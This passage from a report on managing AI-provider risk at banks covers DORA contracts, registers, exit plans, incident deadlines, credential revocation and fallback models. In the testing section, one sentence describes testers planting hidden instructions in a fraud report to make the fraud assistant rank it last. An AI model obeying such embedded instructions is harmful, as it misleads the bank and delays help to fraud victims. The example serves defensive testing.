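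Before signing, the bank must check that the provider is suitable and consider how easily it could switch to another. It then enters the contract in a register of all its ICT suppliers. Financial companies send these registers to their regulators each March, which starts the annual process of choosing the suppliers that the EU will supervise directly, according to De Nederlandsche Bank's *DORA* (2026). The Central Bank of Ireland asked for the 2026 registers as they stood on 31 December 2025 (*Reporting Registers of Information*). On the same timetable, a supplier signed in January 2026 would first appear in the register the bank sends in March 2027. In the meantime, the bank must keep its own copy up to date and tell the regulator about planned contracts for critical functions.

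Under DORA, every ICT contract must state where the provider will process and store data, and how the bank will get its data back if the provider closes. The provider must also help after an incident, either free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. A contract for a critical function must also include notice periods, reporting duties and the right to inspect and audit the provider. DORA does not specify how many hours the provider has to warn the bank of a breach, so the bank has to negotiate that figure.

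The contract must also say whether the provider may subcontract a critical service, and the bank must judge whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service. These rules would cover the cloud company that runs the model, but they might not cover a company that hosts only the provider's research machines. The second intruder reached Fireworks through such a company.

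For a critical function, the bank needs an exit plan that lets it leave the provider without disrupting its business. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and test the plan. The contract must include a transition period in which the provider continues the service while the bank moves. This period helps if the provider raises its prices or closes the service, but after a breach the bank may want to disconnect within the hour.

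At least once a year, the bank must test the systems that support critical functions. Institutions selected by regulators must also undergo a tougher test at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. The model provider may have to take part, and several banks can share one test. To test the fraud assistant, the testers could submit a fraud report containing hidden instructions to rank that report last.

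If a breach at the provider seriously affects the fraud system, the bank must send its regulator an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. A separate EU regulation sets the deadlines, with the initial notification due within four hours of the bank classing the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after the bank learns of it. Because the 24-hour limit starts only when the bank learns of the incident, a provider that stays silent for weeks doesn't make the bank miss its deadline, but the silence also delays the bank's customers in responding to the breach.

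### Direct supervision of AI developers

European regulators can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and supervise it directly. They had designated 19 by November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

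Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation and gives the regulators six months to decide. The regulators also count banks that use a supplier indirectly, so an AI developer could qualify even if most banks use its models through a cloud company.

Designation would affect American developers because financial companies may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Supervisors could then inspect the developer and issue recommendations. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. A bank also remains responsible for the suppliers it chooses, even when they are supervised.

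The UK has a similar regime for suppliers whose failure could affect several financial institutions, according to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on supervising these suppliers.

### An employee's own OAuth grant

Suppose one of the bank's fraud analysts connects a free AI note-taking tool to her work mailbox, much as the Vercel employee did with Context.ai. The tool fits DORA's definition of an ICT service, but the duties on registers, contract terms and exit plans apply to "contractual arrangements". The bank itself made no arrangement with the tool's maker, because the analyst accepted the terms on her own. Even if a court decided that she had accepted them for the bank, nobody at the bank would have known to add the tool to the register.

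The bank would have no right to a warning or an audit, and no plan for leaving the supplier. It would still have to protect its data and record incidents. If someone stole the tool's token and used it to read customers' fraud reports, the bank might have to report a major incident involving a supplier it did not know it had.

The bank can close much of this gap by comparing the register every month with the identity system's list of applications that have access to company data. If an application is on the identity system's list but not in the register, an administrator should either approve and register it or revoke its access.

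### Other rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

Most companies are not banks, and their duties depend on what they do or sell.

| Rule | Main duty relevant to AI suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services must manage security risks from their direct suppliers | Applies through national laws, which were due in October 2024 |
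| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices must give a first warning of exploited flaws and severe incidents within 24 hours | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | High-risk AI systems must resist attacks such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs | Moved from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
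| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Would extend security duties to more suppliers, including firms that manage other companies' IT | Still a bill in October 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile (US) | Advice from NIST on applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI | Voluntary; NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 |

Banks follow DORA in place of the overlapping parts of NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products such as an AI code editor, but generally not a model that customers use only through an API. The AI Act treats systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 15 would therefore probably not apply to the fraud assistant, but it could apply to the same model if the bank used it to assess loan applicants.

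Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has kept changing. In August, Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* that the government was considering a ban on buying from risky vendors. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry.

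### What questionnaires and contracts are worth

Companies usually assess a supplier by sending it a security questionnaire and asking for certificates. DORA lists questionnaires among the acceptable forms of testing, alongside code reviews and simulated attacks. Critics object that the answers show little about a supplier's actual security, and the breaches of 2026 support this criticism. Vercel encrypted its customers' secrets, and LiteLLM recorded leaked keys for revocation. Both companies could have truthfully reported these measures on a questionnaire, but neither measure stopped the attackers.

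Defenders of supplier rules reply that a contract gives the customer rights it can use later. If the supplier must give notice within a set period, that notice can start the customer's own response. An audit right lets the customer examine the supplier's systems instead of relying on its answers. Under DORA, a bank must be able to end a contract if the supplier has shown weaknesses in protecting data.

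These rights have limits. A supplier can warn only about a breach it has noticed, and any compensation under the contract will not recover stolen data. A small bank is unlikely to have the staff to audit a large model developer. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the two sides may agree on a different form of assurance, possibly another certificate.

On balance, the notice clause is more useful than the questionnaire if the customer can act quickly on a warning. Asking a supplier for a demonstration is also a better test than a questionnaire. For example, the bank could ask the provider to list every credential it holds for the bank, then time how long the two companies take to cancel one.

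### Cutting off a breached provider

When the warning comes, the bank can follow five steps:

1. **List every grant and key.** The list should exist already, with an owner and cancellation instructions for each entry. It covers credentials that the provider holds for the bank's systems, and keys that the bank uses to call the provider.
2. **Revoke them, starting with the most dangerous.** Staff should save the access logs at the same time, because some services delete them after a few weeks.
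3. **Find the secrets in the data the provider kept.** The bank searches its own copies of prompts, traces and uploaded files for passwords and keys, then replaces them. It should assume that the provider kept more than it promised.
4. **Switch to another model or to manual work.** Step 2 may already have stopped the assistant, so this has to start at the same time.
5. **Prove that access has ended.** Staff try each old credential and confirm that the system refuses it. They repeat the test after the longest-lived access token should have expired, and search the logs for any use after the revocation.

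The following order for step 2 puts the credentials that could do the most damage first:

| Order | Credential | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrator keys, and cloud roles that trust the provider's account | A thief can use them to get more credentials |
| 2 | Grants that allow sending, changing or paying | The damage may be impossible to undo |
| 3 | Grants and storage keys that allow only reading | A thief can copy customer data |
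| 4 | Keys for calling the model | Misuse mainly costs money, and a spending cap limits it |

A key in the last group should move up if it also gives access to stored prompts or files. For OAuth grants, the bank should disable the provider's whole application where it can, so that nobody overlooks a token.

The order of revocation matters because the work takes time. If a provider holds 40 credentials and each takes six minutes to find and cancel, one administrator needs four hours. An administrator who starts with the most dangerous credentials would cancel the top ten in the first hour.

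The tests in step 5 show that the old credentials no longer work, but they cannot show whether the thief still has a copy of the data. Neither can a provider's written promise that it has deleted everything. The bank can plant a decoy password in the files it shares and set an alert for any attempt to use it. An alert would show that someone had read the files, but the absence of one would not prove that nobody had.

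### Replacing the model

A bank that replaces one AI model with another cannot check that the two are identical, as it could with files copied to another storage company, because different models give different answers to the same prompt. Instructions that the bank refined for the old model may not work properly with the new one, and the new model may return its ranking in a format that the bank's software cannot read. It may also be more vulnerable to hidden instructions.

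Models can differ in these ways even when their average scores are similar. Suppose the old and new models each classify 95% of past fraud reports correctly as urgent or not urgent. If they make their mistakes on different reports, they disagree on 10%, or 200 reports a day. Staff who had learned to watch for the old model's typical mistakes would have to learn to spot the new model's.

Detecting rare mistakes also requires a large test. Suppose the bank tries the new model on 300 urgent reports and the model misses none. Its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass the same test about one time in 20. If the bank receives 200 urgent reports a day, the model could miss about two a day.

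The bank therefore needs to choose and test its second model before anything goes wrong, then repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or either provider changes its model. This costs money every year for a system the bank may never use. However, providers retire old models, so the bank will eventually have to test a replacement anyway.

A second AI provider helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Both providers may rent servers from the same cloud company, or a bank may keep the keys to both in one gateway. The European Central Bank (ECB) advised financial institutions to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

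Manual work avoids this dependence but is slow. If a person takes three minutes to rank a fraud report, ten employees working eight hours each would finish 1,600 of 2,000 reports and leave 400 for the next day. The bank could reduce the danger with a rule such as temporarily blocking the card whenever a customer reports an unknown payment from the past hour.

The bank will probably use its fallback more often for ordinary faults than for attacks. Third parties caused a third of the ICT failures covered by the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* gives a lower share, about one in five, but only for cyber incidents at euro area banks. It also reports that malicious actions made up a fairly small share of major incidents. Neither figure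 separates AI providers from other suppliers.

### Targets that a bank can measure

DORA requires exit plans and tests but does not set a maximum time for revoking a supplier's access. A bank could start with these targets for a critical AI supplier and adjust them after its first drill:

| Measure | Target | Comparison from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier warns the bank after discovering a possible breach | 24 hours | Fireworks first warned Uber after 3 days and Notion after 27 |
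| Bank revokes the first two groups of credentials | 1 hour after the warning | Notion disconnected Fireworks overnight |
| Bank revokes all the supplier's credentials | 4 hours after the warning | Drift's Salesforce tokens worked for 12 days after the first known thefts |
| Bank revokes its own key after finding a leak | 1 hour | LiteLLM's leaked key still worked after 136 days |
| Second model or manual process takes over | 4 hours | No comparable figure |
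| Grants that have a named owner and a register entry | 100% | Vercel had no contract with Context.ai |

Even the one-hour target would be too slow against thieves as fast as the Drift attackers, but revoking the stolen Amazon Bedrock key on the first day would have prevented its bulk use.

The bank can find out whether it meets these targets only by revoking real credentials in a drill, perhaps twice a year on a quiet morning. The drill will probably break something that nobody had linked to the supplier. Zscaler could have used a drill to find out in a morning whether anything still used its old Drift token, with staff ready to restore whatever broke.
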